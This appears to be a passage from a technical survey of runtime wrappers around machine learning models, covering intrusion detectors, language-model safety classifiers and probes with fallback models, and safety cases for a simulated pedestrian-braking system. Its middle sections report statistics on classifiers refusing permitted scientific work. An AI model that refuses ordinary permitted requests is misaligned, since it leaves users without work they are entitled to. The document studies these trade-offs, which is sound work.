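They tested the detector with a simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer. To imitate new kinds of attack, they left one kind at a time out of the training data. Two of these attacks guess passwords, for the file-transfer service FTP and the remote-login service SSH, and the third infiltrates a network. The last three columns show the AUROC for detecting each one:

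| Classifier | Accuracy on known traffic | Time per packet | FTP attack | Infiltration | SSH attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 99.26% | 145 µs | 0.864 | 0.882 | 0.912 |
| Convolutional | 99.40% | 173 µs | 0.806 | 0.964 | 0.709 |
| Transformer | 99.65% | 2,418 µs | 0.994 | 0.967 | 0.990 |

The normalising-flow detector took 33–40 microseconds per packet, depending on which layer it read. An alternative based on the Mahalanobis distance took 24–60. The flow adds less than 2% to the transformer's running time but 23–28% to the fully connected network's. Matejek and colleagues describe the detector's time as a small fraction of the classifier's, which is true of the transformer but not of the fully connected network.

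Choosing a primary model that suits the detector causes the larger slowdown. The transformer is hardly more accurate on known traffic than the fully connected network, but it takes almost 17 times as long. Its main benefit is better detection of new attacks. At these average speeds, one processor handling packets one after another could classify about 6,900 a second with the fully connected network and 410 with the transformer.

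These times come from a workstation with a powerful GPU and a 24-core processor. They do not show whether the detector would meet a deadline on a small board that also runs other programs.

The transformer system caught every packet of the FTP attack at a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar packets. But the test data had 1,624 familiar packets for each attack packet, so the system would raise about 81 false alarms for each attack packet it caught.

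Matejek and colleagues suggest using the transformer for important machines, such as email servers. For less sensitive traffic that needs faster processing, they suggest the fully connected network, with its highest class probability as the detection score. This score adds almost no processing time but gives little protection. At the same threshold, it caught 0.1% of packets from the FTP attack, 12% from the infiltration and 1.5% from the SSH attack. Adding the normalising flow to the same network raised these shares to 7%, 30% and 31%, and added about 40 microseconds per packet.

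## Safety classifiers around language models

Companies that offer large language models also put wrappers around them. The primary model writes the answer, while one or more safety classifiers score the user's request, the answer or the model's internal activations. If a score passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to a different model.

Developers train safety classifiers to recognise defined kinds of harmful content, such as help with making chemical weapons, whether or not the wording is familiar. This makes them different from OOD detectors, which should flag unfamiliar inputs even when they are harmless. For example, an OOD detector should flag a cooking question in a rare dialect, but a safety classifier should let it through. A safety classifier's alarm also does not mean that the model is likely to be wrong, because the danger of a harmful request is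 that the model would answer it correctly.

The threshold, the computation required and the fallback still matter as they do for OOD detectors. For a safety classifier, a false alarm is one raised on a request that the system could have answered safely.

### Refusals and computation in 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a wrapper that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built from two classifiers, each itself a language model. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used another model to generate training examples from it.

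One classifier reads the request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold, so one mistakenly high score can end it, much as a single alarm stopped the simulated car for the rest of its run.

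An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the team had prioritized robustness. For a later version, which covered chemical weapons, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted content. They also reset the thresholds for the two classifiers, trying many pairs and keeping the one that caught the most harmful requests within set limits on false alarms.

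The later version blocked 95% of a set of automated attempts to obtain forbidden information, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals amounts to only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

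The false positive rate depends on the definition of harm as well as the threshold. When the constitution also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same methods produced a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai.

### A cheap detector that calls an expensive one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both drawbacks. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request, which gave better protection but needed 50% more computation. They then split the work into stages. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more.

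If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one escalates a share $e$ of the traffic, then:

$$\text{average cost} = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the team's first staged system, the lighter classifier used about a third as much compute as the heavier one and escalated about 10% of exchanges. By this formula, the system used on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the heavier classifier on everything. The lighter classifier accounted for 77% of that, so reducing its compute was the obvious way to save more.

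The team replaced it with a linear probe, a built-in detector that computes a weighted sum of activations the language model already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The computation required then depends almost entirely on the share of exchanges the probe escalates, which was about 5.5%.

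| System | Computation, relative to the first system | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Staging produced only part of the reduction in compute. Between the second and third rows, a newer classifier and more efficient software would have cut compute to a third even without staging.

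Much of the fall in refusals came from something other than the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The probe system refuses slightly more often than the system with two staged classifiers. All these figures include justified refusals, so the false alarm rates are lower.

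The savings did not visibly weaken protection. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the probe system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest design. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems.

The probe can raise many false alarms because each one uses extra computing time but does not itself block an answer. It escalated about 110 exchanges for every one that the full system refused. But if the probe does not escalate a harmful exchange, the more compute-intensive classifier never checks it, so setting the probe's threshold too high would weaken the whole system.

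To prevent a single odd token from triggering an alarm, the team trained the probe on the average score of the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\big)$$

$\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −2, the average is about −1.4, which the probe classifies as harmless. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

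The training labels caused another problem because they describe whole exchanges, and a harmful answer may begin with the same harmless sentences as a safe one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on those sentences. The team therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. This weighting lets the probe give harmless openings a low score, and it heavily penalises confident false alarms.

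Each new language model needs a new probe. But the errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, so the system combines the probe's and classifier's scores for every escalated exchange. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two thresholds for Google's Gemini models. The system relies on the probe's score when it is clearly low or clearly high and uses a language model only when the score falls in between. Narrowing that middle range saves computation, but the probe then makes more of the final decisions, including some that are false alarms.

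### One model with and without its classifiers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 allows an unusually direct comparison because the two models have identical weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for general use and has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building rival models. The cybersecurity safeguard is again a probe followed by a language-model classifier.

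After an alarm, Anthropic's apps pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notify the user. The programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to access the model, blocks the request unless the developer has set up a fallback.

Anthropic published scores for both versions on four tests of programming and computer use:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
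|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The classifiers barely lowered scores on three of the tests. On Terminal-Bench, where models work through a command line, 20.9% of the attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, which leads Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points. If the affected attempts were typical, the fallback should have lowered the score by only about 1.1 points. The newer model may have its largest lead on the flagged tasks, or switching models partway through a task may itself hurt performance. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the test has only 89 tasks.

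Anthropic did not report a like-for-like cybersecurity score for Fable 5, on the grounds that its classifiers fire so consistently that it performs almost the same as Opus 4.8. In ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Mythos 5 reached 78% of the test's milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%, so the classifiers could reduce performance by about half. But they fired after 27 turns on average, and Anthropic did not publish what Fable 5 had achieved by then or what Opus 4.8 added.

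Anthropic also did not publish life-science scores for Fable 5. On the hardest problems in BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40.0%. A biologist whose requests all fell back to Opus 4.8 would therefore lose about six points on such problems, but would get no answers if there were no fallback.

### Scores with and without the fallback

Outside evaluators could not test Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to count Fable 5's refusals. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares language models, used Opus 4.8 as the fallback and scored the combination at 64.9 on its index, the highest score at the time. About 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, went to the fallback. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions.

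That is far above the 0.05% of requests in the earlier study, but the two rates measure different things. Fable 5's classifiers cover more topics, and a session can contain many requests. Even a classifier that stopped 0.05% of requests at random would interrupt about 1% of sessions with 20 requests each.

Vals AI, another evaluator, tested the later Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated the scores with every task that had used a fallback counted as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes these results:

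| Test | Score with fallback | Score if fallback counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The fallback was involved in 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench tasks and 195 of 262 SRE Bench tasks. The scores imply that the system solved 16 of the 23 and 32 of the 195. The difference between the columns shows how much the fallback adds to the score. Measuring how much the classifiers lower the score would require the score of Fable 5.1 without them.

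*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty rather than from the fallback.

### How an average hides the specialists

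Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, of which biologists send 100:

| Users | Requests | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 99,900 | 10 | 0.01% |
| All | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% |

The developer can truthfully report an average refusal rate of 0.05% even though the system refuses 40% of biologists' requests. If a group sends a share $s$ of all requests and the average refusal rate is $r$, the group's own rate can be as high as $r/s$, so the average is less informative about smaller groups.

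The chance of a refusal also grows with the number of requests in a project. If a classifier independently blocks each of a chemist's requests with 2% probability, a project with 30 requests has a 45% chance of at least one interruption.

Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions. According to *The Batch*, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, a broad average, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. These are exam questions, so most of the refusals were presumably false alarms.

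The fallback recovered nearly all of that loss. Anthropic measured 94.1% for Mythos 5 on the same questions, about a point above Vals AI's score for Fable 5 with its fallback, although the two companies' test settings may have differed. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA among the four tests that the fallback affected most. If an older model can also answer an exam question, falling back to it after a false alarm loses little accuracy, but without a fallback the system gets no credit for that question.

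LatchBio, which develops biology benchmarks, ran Fable 5.1 on its tests 10,552 times. The system refused all of the long tasks and answered seven of the 100 tasks in TxBench-PP, one of the company's therapeutics tests. It nearly always refused work on dangerous pathogens, but it also refused some analyses of how human genetic variants affect drug response. It never refused tasks on laboratory animals such as zebrafish.

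Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands, so the user paid for an analysis but got no result. The refusal rate also depended on the software used to run the model. On one test, the system refused 49.3% of the time with one program and 16.8% with another. A refusal rate measured in a chat window may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a laboratory's own software.

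Developers can reduce false alarms by changing what they block or whom they block. With Opus 5, Anthropic kept Fable 5's safeguards but began allowing some work on vulnerabilities in source code. It also planned to give vetted biologists access to Mythos 5's biology abilities, which would spare them false alarms without loosening the classifiers for everyone else.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but it counted a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block that use. A security engineer who tests her own company's network may make requests in a category that Anthropic blocks on purpose. She would get no answer, but the refusal would not count as a false positive.

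## Wrappers in safety cases

Developers of a car or an aircraft usually have to persuade someone else with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A wrapper can make the argument easier because the developers no longer have to show that the primary model is almost always right. But they then need evidence about the wrapper too, including how many correct answers it rejects.

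### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, for example that a car brakes for pedestrians, and only for pedestrians, on country roads by day. The developers divide this into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test report. The argument explains why the narrower claims together establish the broad one. The case also records the operational design domain (ODD) and any assumptions. An assessor may accept every test result and still reject the argument, perhaps because all the test images came from a simulator.

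AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of the safety case that concerns a machine learning component. Borg and colleagues, who applied it to SMIRK, describe six stages:

1. Scoping: decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to help meet.
2. Requirements: turn these into measurable requirements on the component.
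3. Data: collect separate data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Learning: train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verification: test it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Deployment: install the component and test the whole system in its operating conditions.

Each AMLAS stage produces its own argument, and the whole process yields 34 items such as specifications, data sets and test logs. AMLAS assumes that an earlier hazard analysis correctly defined the system's safety requirements. If that analysis missed a hazard, the system could be unsafe even if the AMLAS argument has no faults.

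A wrapper can enter the argument in several ways:

- The developers can make rejection a requirement on the component, so that it has to reject certain inputs as well as answer others correctly.
- They can present the wrapper as a runtime mitigation, which limits the harm from errors that remain after training.
- They can use it to check that the stated operating conditions still hold, since the evidence applies only within the ODD.

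*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor that checks operating conditions for a model that inspects photographs of welds in a Renault factory. The team altered the brightness of test images, found the range outside which the model's performance dropped sharply, and set the monitor to raise an alarm outside that range. They set limits for blur in the same way. These limits mark where the model stops working well, which may differ from where the training data end.

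An out-of-distribution alarm does not mean that the system is in danger. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system may handle an unfamiliar situation safely, but the safety case cannot guarantee that it will. They also criticise papers that treat "out of distribution" as another word for "unsafe".

### SMIRK's requirements and results

SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team derived two requirements for the machine learning component. It must identify pedestrians when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The autoencoder is meant to meet the second requirement.

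The team also set numerical limits. The table shows four of them with the results on the verification images, which engineers from a different company tested independently of the model's developers:

| Measure | Limit | Model alone | Model with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
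| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The rates divide by all images at that distance, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect system would identify only about 96%.)

The model alone produces twice as many false positives as the limit allows. Adding the detector brings false positives within the limit but reduces the margin on every other measure. The safety case therefore depends on the detector, even though the detector makes SMIRK worse at finding pedestrians.

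The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to have more than one miss, but the published results apply a limit of 3%. One of the two figures is presumably a mistake. The model alone meets both limits, but SMIRK with the detector meets only the 3% limit.

### How the team set the detector

The team chose the primary model's confidence threshold, 0.448, to keep false positives at 0.1% per image on the validation data. They set the autoencoder's threshold to reject about as many validation images as there were outliers, rather than deriving it from a requirement. Cylinders made up 0.23% of the development data, so if the 27,843 validation images had the same share, they included about 64 cylinders. With more cylinders in the data, the same procedure would have produced a stricter detector.

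The detector's performance also depended on which part of the image the autoencoder processed. At first it processed the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a small object hardly affected the score, so the detector could not reject the basic shapes. The final version processes only the region around the primary model's box, after that region is stretched to a standard shape.

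This makes the detector better at rejecting false pedestrians but probably worse at checking the ODD, since it no longer receives most of the scene. It runs only after the model has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot catch pedestrians the model misses, and the safety case cannot count it as protection against those misses.

### Whom the detector rejects

On the internal test images, the detector added only 21 missed pedestrians. On the verification images it added 2,762. The team had deliberately used different simulated people in each data set. Published results by sex and age show where the additional misses came from, since the only man in the verification data was a construction worker:

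| Pedestrian | Missed by the model alone | Missed with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

These figures cover all distances, and nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the misses the detector added, and every added miss was within 50 metres. This is probably because the detector's training images showed only three people, all in casual or business clothes.

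The verification data contain similar numbers of images of each person. If that also holds within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 8% of the close images, although it met the 7% limit on average. SMIRK must also identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the numerical limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker.

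The rate per image may also understate how often SMIRK would fail to brake. SMIRK never reverses a rejection, so one rejected image is enough to prevent braking. If the rejected images were spread over many encounters, SMIRK would fail to brake for far more than 8% of workers.

Tests of the whole system revealed no such failure. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, four of them with the worker, and the team reports that it also passed 25 slightly varied repeats. In two of the original encounters, it still hit the pedestrian because it had too little distance to stop. It never braked for the basic shapes. But the eight encounters with the worker, counting repeats, are weak evidence because, even if they were independent, eight successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence.

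In the safety case, the team concludes that the component meets its requirements within SMIRK's small ODD. They do not claim that SMIRK is safe on real roads, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They also note that the simulator contains only what someone adds to it, so the tests include few of the objects that a real camera might mistake for a person.

### A measurable requirement for the detector

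Hodge and colleagues recommend requiring a false alarm rate at a stated detection rate. SMIRK's detector has no such requirement, but the system's other limits are enough to calculate one. Here a true alarm is the rejection of a false positive, and a false alarm is the rejection of a correctly identified pedestrian.

On the 158,066 verification images within 80 metres, the model produced 330 false positives. The limit of 0.1% allows 158, so the detector has to remove at least 172, or 52%. The model also identified 151,976 pedestrians correctly. SMIRK has to retain 147,002 of these to keep the identification rate at 93%, so the detector may reject at most 3.3%.

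The detector would then have to reject at least 52% of false positives and no more than 3.3% of correct identifications. SMIRK's detector rejected 93% and 1.8%, respectively. It would have failed if the team had applied the 3.3% limit to each kind of pedestrian, because it rejected 3.8% of the correct identifications of the construction worker across all distances.

Other measures can leave the false alarm rate unclear. An independent laboratory tested Kaakai and Raffi's monitor on 11,000 images. For vertical motion blur, the monitor detected 90% of the images with medium or heavy blur, and 68% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply a false alarm rate of 42% if half the test images had such blur, but 4.7% if only a tenth did. A developer who knows only the share of correct alarms cannot predict how often the monitor would interrupt a factory where nearly all the photographs are sharp.

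### Needless interventions as hazards

A hazard analysis has to cover what happens when the wrapper is wrong. Kaakai and Raffi list design principles that large companies drew up in a French research programme, one of which is that a monitor must not itself have an unacceptable effect on safety.

The effect of a false alarm depends on the fallback. In SMIRK, it prevents the car from braking for a real pedestrian, while in the co-designed system with two triggers, described earlier, it makes the car brake for no reason. If developers recorded both only as false alarms that reduce availability, they would leave a potentially fatal failure out of the analysis.

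SMIRK's team rated a missed pedestrian as slightly more severe than needless braking but much easier for the driver to control, so they chose not to have the system brake after an alarm. An earlier workshop, reported in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, had concluded that needless braking was the main hazard.

These ratings justify a detector that sometimes prevents necessary braking, but only while an attentive person is driving. The driver has less than four seconds to react and may not know that SMIRK has rejected the pedestrian. The earlier paper suggests a dashboard light to show whether the system is within its ODD. The light would help at night or in fog, but not when SMIRK rejects a single pedestrian. A driverless car would have no one to compensate for a false alarm, so the detector would need a much lower false alarm rate.

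The hazard analysis also affects whether the detector is worth having. On the verification images, the detector removed nine of SMIRK's correct identifications for every false positive. If those images had the same mix of objects as the road, and each image counted as a separate event, the detector would reduce harm only if a needless stop were more than nine times as harmful as a missed pedestrian. But 97% of the images showed a pedestrian. On a real road, cones and posts may be far more common than people, which would favour the detector. The developers therefore need to estimate how often the car will meet each kind of object.

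### How much credit a detector can earn

Suppose a system is dangerous only when the model makes an error and the detector lets it through. Multiplying the two failure rates is tempting but requires them to be independent. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{model error}) \times P(\text{no alarm}\,|\,\text{model error})$$

The last term is the probability that the detector fails to flag an input that this model gets wrong. It equals the detector's average miss rate only if this model's errors are no harder to detect than other errors.

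In this invented example, 1% of a million images have strong glare from a low sun. Both the model and the detector learned from images without glare. The team tests the detector by itself by inserting artificial errors evenly across all the images and counting how many the detector misses.

| Images | Number | Model errors | Detector's miss rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glare | 990,000 | 495 | 1% | 5 |
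| Glare | 10,000 | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 995 | 1.6% on average | 305 |

Multiplying the totals gives an estimate of about 16 undetected errors, but the actual number is 305, 19 times as many. The detector misses 1.6% of the artificial errors but 31% of the model's own errors, because half of the model's errors occur in glare.

Without evidence about the overlap, the only safe upper limit on the rate of undetected errors is the smaller of the two failure rates. In the example this is the model's error rate, so the safety case could not claim any risk reduction from the detector. However, if the detector is especially good at recognising the images that confuse the model, multiplying the two rates overstates the rate of undetected errors.

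A model and its detector are more likely to fail together if they share training data, sensors or internal features. SMIRK's autoencoder and YOLOv5 learned from the same images and use the same camera, and the autoencoder examines only the region that YOLOv5 selects. Dirt on the lens that hides part of a scene affects both. A built-in detector also shares the model's internal features, so if those features don't distinguish two objects, the detector may not either.

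One of Kaakai and Raffi's principles is the absence of dangerous common failures. Giving the detector a different sensor helps, but it does not make coverage independent of the model, as the simulated car with a lidar monitor showed. The surest way to measure the conditional term is to run the model and the detector on the same inputs and count the model errors that the detector misses, separately for conditions such as glare, rain and distance.

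### The gap between required and achieved error rates

In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) examined one example from the railways and one from the car industry. In both, they found that machine learning performed far below what the safety objectives required. They then described and questioned five ways to reduce the error rate: using several different models, monitoring, letting a classifier reject inputs, conformal prediction (a statistical method for setting error limits) and combining answers over time.

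Suppose, as an invented example, that the objective allows one undetected error in 10 million inputs and the model makes one error in 1,000. The wrapper could then miss only one in 10,000 of the model's errors. Together, the three runway monitors described earlier missed about half the errors.

Proving such a low miss rate would also be difficult. To show at 95% confidence that the wrapper misses no more than one error in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 independent errors, and the wrapper would have to catch all of them. At one error per 1,000 inputs, that would take about 30 million inputs. Testing the complete system directly would also take about 30 million inputs, with no undetected errors.

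Splitting the system into a model and a wrapper therefore saves testing only if the team can produce errors artificially instead of waiting for natural ones. The safety case then has to show that the artificial errors are as hard to detect as real ones.

The gap is smaller if the objective applies to accidents instead of individual wrong answers. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a well-designed system does not let a single wrong answer cause a serious accident, so they are more concerned about a model that keeps failing for some time. Such a design helps when errors are brief and scattered, but less when the cause persists, as glare does, because the model may then be wrong about every image until the train has passed the signal.

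### Uncertainty wrappers

Most detectors return a score with no direct meaning, such as SMIRK's reconstruction error of 0.004. Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed the uncertainty wrapper, which attaches an estimated probability of error to each answer. The wrapper treats the primary model as a black box.

The developers first choose conditions that may affect accuracy and that the system can measure in use, such as rain, darkness or distance. A decision tree uses these conditions to group inputs with similar error rates. The developers then count the model's errors in each group on separate calibration data and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at a chosen level of confidence. In use, the wrapper finds each input's group and reports that group's bound.

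If the model makes no errors on $n$ independent calibration inputs, the bound at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

$$u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

The bound is higher if there are errors. In this invented example, a system may use an answer only if the bound is at most 0.1%:

| Conditions | Share of inputs in use | Calibration images | Errors | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
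| Dry, near | 50% | 20,000 | 2 | 0.031% | 0.056% |
| Dry, far | 30% | 6,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 0.115% |
| Rain | 20% | 4,000 | 12 | 0.49% | 0.67% |

At 95% confidence, the system can use the model in dry conditions at any distance, so its acceptance rate is 80%. At 99.9% confidence, it must also reject distant images, which lowers the acceptance rate to 50%. Lowering the limit from 0.1% to 0.04% at 95% confidence would have the same effect.

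The model made no errors on the distant images, so the system rejects them only for lack of evidence. Another 905 calibration images without an error would bring the bound below 0.1% at 99.9% confidence and restore the lost 30 points. Collecting more data can therefore reduce the loss of availability without changing the model or the safety limit. This would not work for rain, because the observed error rate is already 0.3%.

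The bound is valid only if the inputs in use resemble the calibration data. An uncertainty wrapper therefore also estimates the probability, $v$, that the system is outside its intended scope. If every answer outside the scope counts as wrong, the total bound becomes

$$1 - (1-u)(1-v)$$

With $u = 0.05\%$ and $v = 1\%$, the total is 1.05%, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the operating conditions rather than from the model's measured errors. The estimate of $v$ is also harder to verify, because it concerns situations for which the developers may have no data.

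Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) uses it to limit the share of unsafe situations that a warning system misses, and tests it on driver alerts and robotic grasping. With $n$ examples of unsafe situations, developers can set the warning threshold at the $k$-th lowest danger score among them. A new unsafe situation of the same kind then has a probability of at most $k/(n+1)$ of scoring below the threshold and being missed.

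To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, the developers need at least 19 unsafe examples. With fewer, the system can keep the guarantee only by warning every time. In the paper's experiments, a stricter limit on misses led to more false alarms when examples were few. A poor danger score also raised the false alarm rate, though the miss rate stayed within its limit. A system can therefore meet its guarantee on misses and still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

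The guarantee is also an average over situations like those in the examples, so a 5% miss rate is not guaranteed in glare, or for construction workers, unless the developers calibrate those groups separately. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies such methods to railway signal detection, where a system may have to meet both a strict safety objective and a timetable.

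### Standards for cars and aircraft

The main standards and guidance documents require developers to justify their monitors but do not set a general detection rate or false alarm rate.

ISO 21448, which became a full standard for road vehicles in 2022, covers hazards that can arise even when no part has broken, such as when a camera system cannot recognise a pedestrian in fog. Borg and colleagues followed a draft of it. Under the standard, developers look for conditions that could trigger a hazard and, if the risk is too high, change the system, for example by adding a wrapper. They must assess any new risks the wrapper creates. They then test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They must also watch for new hazards after the vehicle is on the road. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks.

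ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and builds on older standards. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Developers must provide an assurance argument for the AI system and plan how to keep it valid during operation. They can use runtime monitoring as one of their measures, but must justify any credit they claim for it.

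The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about what to monitor. Under its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants should monitor whether inputs stay within the ranges and distribution for which they have shown that the system performs adequately. They should also monitor the outputs and inform users of deviations. If too much risk remains after the other assurance work, they should add another layer of protection, such as a monitor with a backup system. The paper is non-binding guidance. In late 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

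A system could follow EASA's advice on monitoring inputs and still perform poorly if its monitor raised too many alarms. The runway monitors took a similar approach, separately checking the ODD, the image and the model, but together they rejected 39% of the model's correct answers. Developers still have to set numerical limits that suit their own system.

### What to renew after an update

Terrosi and colleagues describe a conflict between two engineering cultures. Safety engineers want a system to change as little as possible and want clear records of every change. Machine learning developers expect to retrain often, and a list of altered network weights does not tell an assessor how the behaviour has changed. The table shows which evidence an update can make obsolete:

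| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Retrained primary model | Accuracy in each important group, the share of the new model's errors that the detector catches, the thresholds of built-in detectors and the bounds of an uncertainty wrapper |
| New detector or threshold | True and false alarm rates in each group, results for the model and detector together, and response times |
| New fallback | The hazard analysis and tests of what the whole system does after an alarm |
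| Wider ODD | The hazard analysis, the data requirements, the data sets and all results based on them |
| New camera or processor | The match between old and new images, alarm rates and response times |

When a model is retrained but its detector is unchanged, the detector's old test results do not show what share of the retrained model's errors the detector catches, as the simulated car example showed. If the detector is a separate wrapper, those results still show how it responds to particular images.

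Some evidence in a safety case can become invalid even if the system is not updated, because the operating environment changes. Hodge and colleagues distinguish sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, from slow ones, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot. A detector that examines one image at a time may miss a slow change, so they recommend also comparing groups of recent inputs with the training data. If the environment has changed permanently, the developers may have to retrain both the model and the detector and revise the operational design domain (ODD) and the safety case.

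Finding the wrapper's mistakes in use requires a suitable record. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* proposes that later versions of SMIRK look for missed pedestrians by checking for times when the driver braked and SMIRK did not. This would also reveal pedestrians whom the out-of-distribution detector had wrongly rejected. Finding needless braking would require a report from the driver, for instance through a button.

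Correcting a mistake can also use up test data. SMIRK's team could add the construction worker to the training images, which would probably stop the detector from rejecting him. But he would then no longer be unfamiliar, so good results for him in the verification data would not show how the detector treats someone else in unusual clothes. The simulator's catalogue has eight pedestrians, and each already appears in one of the three data sets, so the team would need to create new ones.
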